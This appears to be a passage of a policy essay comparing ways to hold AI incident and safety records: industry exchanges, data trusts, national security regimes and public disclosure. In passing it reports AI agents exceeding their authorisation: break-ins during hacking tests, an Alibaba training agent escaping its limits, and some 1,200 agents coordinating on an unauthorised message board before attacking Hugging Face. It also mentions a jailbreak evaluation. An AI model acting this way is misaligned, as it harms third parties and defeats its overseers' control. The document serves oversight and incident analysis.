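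The draft would require prompt reports to a designated official, who would look for trends and issue alerts. It also calls for a mechanism for timely access to logs, system data and model information. When an incident required a department-wide response, someone would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before the system continued operating. Congress would get an annual unclassified report, which could include a classified annex.

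The custodian is the programme's weak part because the official would work for the Defense Secretary, whose department buys the systems and can cancel the contracts. The programme also covers only AI within the department. According to MeriTalk, the committee approved its defence bill by 44 votes to 12 in June. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes a version that the full House had passed by mid-October. The House and Senate would still have to agree on a final text. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill that would have the Defense Secretary write new reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

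#### The industry's own exchange

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a custodian that no government would control, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It is unrelated to the SAFE AI Act in Congress. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for collecting reports of incidents and near misses, finding the controls that keep failing and publishing guidance, "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement". Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal.

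Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which members would report cases where an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation. Members would also report some near misses. They would have to keep the prompts and records of the agent's steps, tool use, permissions and credentials.

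A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days "when appropriate", and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

One clause in the draft seems written with the summer's hacking tests in mind: "Believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident", but the duty to report remains. SAFE would therefore clearly cover Anthropic's break-ins, but less clearly the visa applications, since the model used a public form that anyone can fill in.

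The holders, duties and protections compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who holds the records | What companies report | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST hub (Croxton and colleagues; Robusto) | NIST | Incidents and hazards, voluntarily | Confidentiality; safeguards for whistleblowers |
| CSET hybrid (Dixon and Frase) | Independent outside body | A compulsory list, plus voluntary and public reports | Details left for later |
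| Future Society database (Bloomberg Government) | Federal government | Grave events compulsory, near misses voluntary | Participation as evidence of due care |
| GovAI reforms | Existing state and EU recipients | Near misses and internal incidents, with a duty to preserve data | Trial safe harbours |
| Military programme (House Armed Services Committee) | Defense Department official | Incidents, near harm and vulnerabilities | No retaliation by the department for the report alone |
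| SAFE (Linux Foundation) | Industry exchange | Break-ins, leaks and some near misses, by agreement | Confidentiality; no safe harbour |

### Would immunity shelter negligence?

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay on SAFE by former UN official Gabriel Accascina, praises the limited immunity that pilots get when they report to NASA. A reader commented that offering the same to AI companies would be "a hard sell", especially after a summer of containment failures.

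A safe harbour that forgave the incident itself would deserve criticism. Suppose a company suspects that its test network is connected to the internet, runs its hacking tests anyway, breaks into three other businesses and then files a prompt and honest report. Forgiving the break-ins would leave the victims to bear the losses and give other companies less reason to check their networks.

A better version is a use restriction, which would keep the report out of court. Victims could still sue over the event and demand the logs. US law already makes roughly this distinction in medicine, where legal privilege covers the analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations but not the medical records themselves.

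The logs still expose the company to legal risk. The newsletter TinyFish quotes a line from the SAFE draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff can request evidence a company saves to help the industry. This is a good reason not to join a voluntary scheme. But if the law requires a company to keep its transcripts whether or not it reports, reporting no longer creates that risk. Reporting still adds a candid explanation, which the safe harbour covers, and it tells the victim there is something to sue over, which the safe harbour doesn't cover.

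#### "On the basis of that report alone"

Under the military draft, the department may not take adverse contract action, adverse personnel action or other retaliation against a good-faith reporter "on the basis of that report alone". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), warns that this may give contractors less security than they hope for. A contractor might report that its agent exceeded its limits. If officials then asked for the logs, discovered that the contractor had skipped a required check and cancelled the contract, they could plausibly say that they acted on the logs. The clause also would not bind a court or another agency.

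Congress could close this gap by also forbidding "derivative use", meaning the use of evidence that officials found only because the report led them to it. That would reassure contractors but be the easiest protection to abuse. A company that had broken the rules could report everything at once, then argue that every later discovery came from its own report. Prosecutors would have to prove where they got each document. For a department that depends on these systems in the field, the narrower clause is probably the less risky option, though companies will report fewer of their own violations.

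*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pairs liability safe harbours with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that approved auditors could help catch it. The sanctions matter because a protected report is useful only if it's true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would limit the protection, with liability for severe harms and "no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop to a wider system of oversight. These positions are reasonably compatible. A company would keep its protection if it reported a mistake honestly, lose it if the report was false, and owe compensation for serious harm in either case.

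#### Do companies need the protection?

The invented company would never report at a cost of 10, but real companies sometimes report without protection. Anthropic published its October account with no safe harbour. SAFE doesn't offer one either, and an Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" from companies, which were used to sharing information about security threats. But nobody has yet had to file a painful report with SAFE, so this is weak evidence. Anthropic's account left out names and some details. Protection would probably improve the detail in reports more than it would increase the number of events the public hears about.

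Jeanmarie thinks a well-designed system would reduce litigation risk anyway. A company in court has to show it acted reasonably, and one that had studied other companies' incidents and made improvements would have documents to prove it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the same reporter that incident reports could invite lawsuits. Both may be right, but about different companies. If the custodian warned everyone that a broken practice page can send a model to the real page, a developer that fixed its tests would look careful, while one that ignored the warning would look worse than if it had never received it.

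Thierer also worries that sweeping requirements would burden developers and collect information of little use. That concern would support a narrow compulsory list, but it would be a poor reason to leave out near misses, which are useful mostly in bulk.

### How a data trust would work

A safe harbour limits what courts and regulators may do with a report. It doesn't limit what the custodian may do with it. One proposed answer is a data trust, which borrows from the old legal arrangement in which one person looks after property for another. It would work roughly like this for the records of the visa applications:

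1. Anthropic would be the settlor, the party that puts something into the trust. It would hand over a copy of the transcripts and its own analysis, with legal rights to store, study and share them. The rights matter because English law, for one, doesn't generally treat information as property.
2. A trustee would take control of those rights and hold them separately from its own assets. Anthropic could not take them back just because the findings were embarrassing, unless the founding document allowed it.
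3. The founding document would name the beneficiaries, the people for whose benefit the trustee holds the rights. They might be the other developers, people whom AI systems could harm, or the public at large.
4. The trustee would owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, a strict legal duty of loyalty. It could not sell the transcripts for its own profit, or hide a failure as a favour to a donor.
5. Access rules would turn that duty into daily decisions. Another developer's safety team might read the full trace, while the public would get a summary without the engineers' names.

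Accascina offers a good default for the last step: "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and temporary. The company involved could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

#### What happened when people tried it

Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence set out the best-known version of a data trust in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019). They were worried that individuals have little power to bargain alone over their personal data. In their proposal, people would pool their data rights under a professional trustee and could choose among trusts with different aims. With AI safety records, however, the settlors would be some of the most powerful companies in the world, and most of the people who need the trustee's loyalty would have contributed nothing. A company that dislikes a trust's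 terms can decline to contribute its records.

The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, ran three data trust pilots with government support and published its lessons in 2019. The pilots explored sharing data to fight the illegal wildlife trade, reduce food waste and improve services in the London borough of Greenwich. The institute found plenty of interest, but its legal advisers concluded that trust law was a poor fit and that contracts or a company structure could work better. The pilots mainly tested designs, so they provide little evidence about how a trustee behaves after years of pressure from its contributors.

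Sidewalk Toronto is the best-known failure. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a neighbourhood full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront and proposed an independent trust to control the data. Critics objected that the company that stood to gain from the data was designing the body that would supervise it. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser in 2018 because outside companies would not have had to remove identifying details when they collected data. Sidewalk dropped the trust in 2019 and abandoned the project in 2020, citing economic uncertainty. The trust was only one of the project's problems, but SAFE runs a similar risk because its first rules are also coming from companies with an interest in them. Cisco and CrowdStrike, for instance, sell security products, and the exchange would recommend security controls.

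The EU tried regulation instead. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires data intermediaries to register with the authorities, keep the service in a separate legal entity and not use the data for their own purposes. These are good rules for a neutral intermediary, but they don't oblige anyone to supply data, and few organisations signed up. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary.

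### What if the companies give it nothing?

None of these arrangements gave the trustee power to demand data, which is a serious defect for AI safety records. When SAFE launched, Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance behind it. SAFE's reporting duties would therefore not have bound either company, even though their models had caused the incidents that prompted the proposal.

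A commenter responding to Accascina explained why this matters more in AI than in aviation. Air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place even if the pilot doesn't file a report, but a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no independent way to see what they leave out. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record, which is a fair but modest point.

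A legal duty to report doesn't fully solve the problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two cases from 2026 that came to light later. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, to the EU's AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. It suggests interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening the incentives for voluntary reports.

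A custodian could also collect reports from people other than the developer. SAFE invites cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, and Hugging Face, which has itself been the victim of an incident, helped write the draft. The commenter mentions a case in which an agent in training at the Chinese company Alibaba escaped its limits. A cloud firewall caught it before the training team understood what had happened, so whoever ran the firewall had the first useful record.

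Wei and Heim found that several industries gather reports this way. One American database of dam failures and near failures combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. The reporting network for pesticides includes farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. Eight of the nine industries they studied had official systems in addition to independent databases. On their own, independent databases tend to lack cooperation from companies and the details needed to learn from an incident.

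Outsiders can tell a custodian that something happened, but explaining why usually requires the developer's transcripts. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the software that runs an agent's tools to a flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. A recorder is useful to investigators only if the company can't erase it and has to hand it over. So the custodian needs a preservation rule and a legal power to request specific logs after a serious incident. This power would make it look a little more like a regulator, which would make some companies more guarded. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for serious incidents. For near misses, which nobody outside the company may ever notice, the custodian would still depend on goodwill and protection.

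### Who would the trustee answer to, and who would pay?

If the contributing companies were the trust's beneficiaries, they could sue a trustee that leaked their secrets, but nobody else could easily sue a trustee that kept too much secret. A trust for the general public would avoid this problem, but it would normally have to be a charitable trust, which state attorneys general supervise in the United States. New York's attorney general also enforces the RAISE Act, so in New York the same official would have the right to question the trustee and to seek penalties from the companies that report to the trustee.

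A private trust document couldn't solve this because it can't stop a court from ordering the trustee to produce its files. Congress or a state legislature would have to write the protection into law, as Congress did when it created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which protects security details that infrastructure owners volunteer. The same statute could set up a board whose members serve fixed terms, require it to report to the legislature, forbid it to give identifiable reports to enforcement agencies, and let people challenge a refusal to publish. The trustee would then owe its loyalty to the public, and developers would be entitled to confidentiality without controlling the collection.

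Accascina would also have international bodies help shape the categories and spread the lessons, without seeing confidential reports or having a veto. He draws on the history of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. By his count, its international legitimacy took roughly twenty years to catch up with the job it was already doing.

Croxton and colleagues estimate that their voluntary hub would cost $10–25 million a year. Congress could fund it, but a hostile Congress could end the funding. Membership fees would spare the taxpayer, but they would let a large developer threaten to leave whenever the trustee published something unwelcome. A compulsory levy that went automatically to the trustee would avoid both problems. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so the upper estimate would be about $5 million each. A compulsory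 system with investigators would cost more. Croxton and colleagues cite $73.9 million in 2024 funding for the federal government's mandatory programme on cyber incidents, which would be just under $15 million each for five companies.

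## The case for national security status

Supporters of national security status worry more about lessons reaching the wrong people than about lessons failing to reach other companies, which is what concerns supporters of an independent custodian. An attacker can use a record of which safeguards fail to find a model's weaknesses, and a rival state can use a record of dangerous abilities to decide which model to steal. Supporters therefore think developers should tell the government first, and security officials should decide who else gets to know.

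### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had already told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

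These were evaluation results, and nothing in the statement suggests that a model disobeyed anyone. A law that covers only incidents would probably not have applied to them.

The case for secrecy is unusually good here because the repair is slow. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so changing the AI models won't remove them. Everyone who relies on the affected algorithms has to replace them, ideally with the newer "post-quantum" standards, which don't share the weaknesses and should withstand a future quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong and expect to finish replacing their own affected algorithms in the first half of 2027, but a hospital or a small bank will probably take longer.

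Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes in detail an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic therefore published when nobody depended on the vulnerable system and kept quiet when many people did. That rule is sensible, and it doesn't require all such records to be secret.

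### When secrecy helps

Suppose one of a system's 100 parts is vulnerable to attack, and a rival needs a week to test each part. Without access to records of the weakness, the rival would take about 50 weeks on average to find it. A published record that names the part would cut this to one week. If the defenders need 20 weeks to replace the part, secrecy gives them an 80% chance of finishing first, while publication leaves them exposed for 19 weeks.

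If the rival has enough AI agents to work 50 times as fast, it can test all 100 points in two weeks. It will then find the weakness long before the defenders finish, regardless of what anyone publishes. In that case, secrecy mostly stops other defenders from learning that they have a problem.

The argument depends on whether rivals can rediscover a weakness faster than defenders can repair it. Two companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses within a few months, which is some evidence that rediscovery is fast, though they didn't specify whether the weaknesses were the same. Their statement also points out that other countries have research labs too. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If they are right, the period in which secrecy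 protects anyone is getting shorter.

The argument is also much stronger for some kinds of record than for others. A red-team finding that includes the exact wording that defeats a safeguard is nearly a set of instructions for an attack. An evaluation showing that a model is good at hacking contains no such instructions, but it could help a spy agency decide whose model to steal. Many near-miss reports would help an attacker very little. For example, a hostile state could probably do little with the knowledge that Claude looks for a live visa form when the practice copy fails to load.

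Once every affected developer has fixed a flaw, the record of it is mainly useful for preventing future flaws. But some AI flaws are hard to fix everywhere, because a trick that works on one model may work on others, and developers cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

### An incident regime for "security-critical" sectors

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting law for the most extreme threats. Ortega, who works at the AI safety lab Apollo Research, calls sectors "security-critical" if they pose extreme risks to national security, where the worst accidents or attacks could kill thousands of people in a short time. Nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms qualify, and Ortega argues that frontier AI development does too.

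Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would break this conclusion into smaller claims and support each with evidence, usually test results. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training to attack an electricity substation.

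An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer discovers that its model is guiding someone through such an attack, the claim has failed and the developer must report it, even if no power is lost. This definition is useful because it covers near misses and has the developer decide much of what counts as an incident before anything goes wrong. It also connects incident records to evaluation records, since each incident shows which test result was misleading.

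The developer would have 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards, the agency could demand logs, documents and access to the model to find the root cause. It could then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical attack in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovering the misuse, and the agency warns the grid operator. Twenty days later, investigators go through the attacker's conversations with the model and find a new trick that got past its safety filter. They turn the trick into a set of tests that all developers are ordered to run before releasing a model, so the lesson reaches developers without anyone having to publish it.

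The proposal has two weaknesses that the events of 2026 make more serious. First, it covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use as well. Second, it rewards vague safety cases, because a developer that claims less has less to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It is still an open question how much an event must weaken a claim before it counts.

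None of the three phases contains a rule on secrecy, and the industries Ortega bases the proposal on are fairly open. In one of the paper's examples, a nuclear plant reported in 2024 that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, though no accident was under way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes such reports online but withholds "safeguards information", which includes details of how a plant would defend itself against attackers. A sector can therefore be vital to national security while most of its incident reports stay public.

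### What critical infrastructure law would do

Proposals for national security status often borrow the language of critical infrastructure. Several American laws use the term, and they do different jobs.

#### Designating a sector

The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water and financial services. Each has a lead federal agency that helps companies assess risks and passes on warnings. Designation doesn't make a company's records secret, and by itself it doesn't require the company to report anything.

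AI developers have no critical infrastructure sector of their own. The large developers probably fall within the information technology sector because they supply software and online services that many organisations use. Those that sell to the military may also belong to the defence industrial base. Creating an AI sector would give developers a lead agency and perhaps more attention, but Congress would still have to write the rules for their records.

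#### Protecting what a company submits

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme covers information rather than industries. Congress created it in 2002 so that infrastructure owners could tell the government about their weaknesses without telling everyone else. It works like this:

1. An owner, operator or industry group voluntarily sends information to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Information that the agency has used its legal powers to demand does not qualify.
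2. The submitter asks for protection in writing and certifies that the information is not normally public. It must concern the security of critical infrastructure, such as a past attack or a test of how well a system would resist one.
3. CISA staff check whether the submission meets these conditions and treat it as protected in the meantime. If it passes, they mark it as PCII. If it fails, they can ask for more explanation before they return or destroy it.
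4. Officials and contractors may read it if they have the right training and need it for their work on protecting infrastructure. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.
5. The submission is exempt from FOIA and from state and local public records laws. Regulators may not base an action on it. Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's written consent, provided the submitter acted in good faith.

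The protection has limits. Prosecutors can use the material in criminal cases, and Congress can see it. Regulators and plaintiffs can still use anything they obtain independently, even if the same facts appear in the submission. If a water company sent CISA a report on a break-in by an AI agent, a court could still order the company to produce its own logs. A company that submits a report must also still file any reports that other laws require.

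The subject-matter test would be the main obstacle for AI records. A red-team finding that a model can seize control of a water plant's pumps would probably pass. A report on the false tip in Philadelphia probably wouldn't, even though police forces belong to the emergency services sector, because the tip didn't threaten anyone's ability to keep operating. PCII could therefore protect some of the most dangerous findings but exclude many mishaps that other developers could learn from.

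#### Making companies report cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once a final rule takes effect. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and sent a draft to the White House on October 1, 2026, and that the draft was still pending there in November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

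It is also unsettled who will have to comply. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover any organisation in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, along with some smaller ones. The biggest AI developers would probably be covered. But *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the final draft is not public and that it is unclear how much CISA changed.

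Even the broad version would suit AI incidents poorly, because it generally puts the duty to report on the victim. After the July breach, Hugging Face might have had to report that someone had broken into its systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI, whose agents broke in, would have had to report anything, since its own network was not the target.

CIRCIA has the use restriction that the state and EU laws on AI lack. A company's required report, and any document it creates solely to prepare that report, cannot be used as evidence in court. Regulators also can't bring a case based on information they obtained only through the report. The underlying logs stay available to courts. Supporters of an independent custodian want similar protection for AI reports, so Congress could copy this restriction without adopting the rest of the national security approach.

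#### Sharing threats voluntarily

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange technical warnings with the government or each other, including through industry groups. A company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. In return, it gets protection from lawsuits over the sharing and exemptions from antitrust and public records laws. The Act could cover many red-team findings, because a method for defeating a security control counts as a threat indicator, but it would not cover most accounts of a model misunderstanding its task.

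Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in 2025. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that in early November three dozen business groups were asking for a ten-year renewal before the Act expired again in December. A company deciding whether to share its worst findings would reasonably want legal protections that last longer.

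#### Classifying the record

Classification is the most restrictive tool. An authorised official decides that releasing certain information could damage national security, and then only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it. The information generally has to belong to the government, come from work done for it or be under its control. A transcript on Anthropic's servers is not classified just because it is dangerous, though an NSA analysis of it could be.

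Classification could make it harder for developers to fix a model, because the engineers who need to do the work may lack security clearance, and foreign nationals usually can't get it. The classification rules forbid officials to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders who can't see a record can't easily tell when officials have broken those rules.

### China's important and core data

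China has a status that sounds much closer to "critical national data". Its 2021 Data Security Law requires stricter protection for "important data". Later rules define this roughly as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. Even tighter controls apply to "core data", a narrower class that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests.

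In China, a company that holds important data usually keeps it, but must name a person responsible for its security, assess the risks regularly and report the results to the authorities. It must also pass a government security assessment before sending the data abroad. Foreign courts and police can't get data stored in China without official approval.

Government departments and regions draw up catalogues of important data, so the treatment of AI test results would depend on how those catalogues describe them. If Alibaba's record of its escaped training agent counted as important, the company would need clearance before sharing it with an American developer that had seen a similar incident. The status would not encourage Alibaba to write a candid account or publish what it learned.

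Since 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, so the state can learn of flaws before they are fixed. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

The American and Chinese tools compare as follows:

| Tool | What it covers | Main effect | Who can still see the record |
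|---|---|---|---|
| Sector designation | An industry | A lead agency, and a basis for reporting duties | Whoever could before |
| PCII | Security information that a company volunteers | Limits on release and on use in lawsuits and regulation | The company, trained officials and contractors |
| Classification | Information that the government owns or controls | Access only with clearance | Cleared people who need it |
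| Important or core data | Listed kinds of data, wherever a company holds them | Security duties and limits on transfer | The company, the authorities and approved recipients |

### The government's testers stop publishing

The US government has already tried keeping one set of evaluation records secret. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models and used to publish some of its findings. In September 2025, it reported that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. Any company choosing a model for customer service would want to know that, and no one could learn the jailbreak from the percentages.

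In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) relays this account from the *Wall Street Journal*, which relied on unnamed sources. The reported reason was growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies.

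Concern about weapons is a good reason to remove details from a report on weapons, but a weaker reason to stop publishing everything, including comparisons like the one CAISI made of DeepSeek. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November, reports that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing and had no permanent leader. Congress had begun asking why in August. The administration has also withheld information about its framework for testing models before release, which is now the subject of a lawsuit.

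Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others replied that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

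The article doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding, but other researchers would now have trouble noticing if someone did. When the centre published its tests, they could at least check its claims against their own.

Developers have their own reasons to be wary of security agencies. Gil recalls that earlier in 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A developer that has seen this may hesitate to send the Pentagon a frank list of its failures, even if it trusts the Pentagon to keep the list secret.

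### What defenders lose

When the government keeps a finding secret, it withholds it from defenders as well as attackers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes one such case. On December 2, the NSA urged the owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA then explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement the next day and named no affected algorithm.

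Security experts had to guess which methods were affected. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected both of the main methods for protecting web traffic. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on a common family called 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source that one of those curves was "broken" in the cryptographic sense.

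Whether or not these guesses are right, a foreign intelligence service can read the same guidance and draw the same inferences, because instructions on what to replace inevitably give some hint of what is wrong. An ordinary system administrator has less time to study the clues and so learns less from them.

Partial secrecy also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged amid the warnings and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography two days before the NSA's announcement, and people mixed up the two. The joint statement of December 5 was partly an attempt to restore calm. Officials and companies could probably have avoided some of the trouble by coordinating their first announcement as carefully as their second.

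#### A "first look" for the NSA

The NSA may want to go further. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who described sweeping limits on such research by AI companies. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work.

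Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on looking for vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro wants to preserve open research and responsible disclosure. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts similarly argue that controls on research would hurt national security. In their own statement, Anthropic and OpenAI side with the critics on this point, even though they are keeping their methods secret. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

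The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so an unfixed flaw can be valuable to it. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for its own use, and Soghoian thinks it is biased towards keeping them.

In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including one that exploited a Windows flaw the agency had reportedly used for years. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Criminals or state hackers soon built the tool into WannaCry, malware that infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. A central store of AI red-team findings would be a similarly attractive target, and the damage from a leak would depend on how many of the flaws were still unfixed.

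#### Different readers, different details

Supporters of secrecy can reply that access doesn't have to be all or nothing. Security teams already mark warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from "red" (named recipients only) to "clear" (anyone). Developers do something similar with their models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers.

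For the cryptographic weaknesses, tiered access could let the discoverers, a few officials and a panel of outside cryptographers see the full method. Maintainers of major software would learn which algorithms it affects. Everyone else would get a deadline and a list of safe replacements. Soghoian wants a similar arrangement, in which cryptographers are briefed and free to talk, and NIST rather than the NSA speaks for the government.

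Tiers would work well for many AI records. Buyers could see how often a model's safeguards failed in a test without seeing the prompts that defeated them. Other governments could get enough detail to repeat the test on the models their hospitals and banks use. But officials will tend to put too much in the top tier, because they can expect blame for a leak but rarely for withholding a useful lesson. A default release date would help. Developers could publish a red-team finding once they had fixed the flaw, and officials who wanted a longer delay would have to justify it to someone outside their agency. The cryptographic findings would probably qualify for an extension, since much of the internet will need longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to replace the affected algorithms.

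## The case for public records

Supporters of public records would let anyone read an AI safety record unless whoever wants to withhold it can name a specific harm that its release would cause, such as giving attackers a working method or exposing a patient's details. US law already applies a version of this rule to government files. Since 2016, a federal agency that wants to withhold a record under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has generally had to foresee a particular harm from its release and show that an exemption applies. Supporters would apply a similar test to records held by companies, which FOIA does not cover.

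### What bystanders are entitled to know

People who live near an American chemical plant can look up what it releases into the air and water. Congress gave them that right in 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. They don't have to prove an injury to see the figures. The argument for public AI records rests on much the same principle, that people exposed to a risk should be able to find out about it.

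Many people exposed to AI incidents never chose to be. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's safety record can buy from another company, but the Philadelphia police could not opt out of the exercise that put a false tip in their spam folder, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI oversight to banking, where outside auditors need to know how the rules define a violation and savers need to know that somebody holds their bank to strong standards. The comparison is fair, but it supports less than full publication, since savers don't expect to see the bank's alarm codes. Bystanders can reasonably ask what happened, how often, which product was involved and whether anyone has fixed the problem, because they need this information to protect themselves or to object. They rarely need the exact prompt that made the model fail.

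*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry and argued that more openness would improve accountability, competition and public trust. California's governor had requested the report, which influenced the debate that led to SB 53. Yet SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, as New York's law does.

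### What outsiders notice

Criminologists use "dark figure" for crimes that never reach the official statistics. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI, where the public mostly sees the misbehaviour that developers choose to publish. Transluce, a research lab, built a record from public traces that the developer did not control. This pushed the earliest known agent activity back from May 2026 to March, and possibly to November 2025.

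Outsiders can establish much more when they have the logs. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face breach, and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the evaluators found in about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Anyone could then compare the company's account with the evaluators'. But OpenAI had invited the evaluators, and a right of access would matter most at a company that would not have invited them.

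The people who run open incident databases have believed for years that incident records should be public. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the AI Incident Database based its identifier system partly on the public lists of software flaws and American aviation accidents. But these databases depend on information that is already public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when developers keep incident records internal, outsiders cannot analyse the causes or hold the developer accountable.

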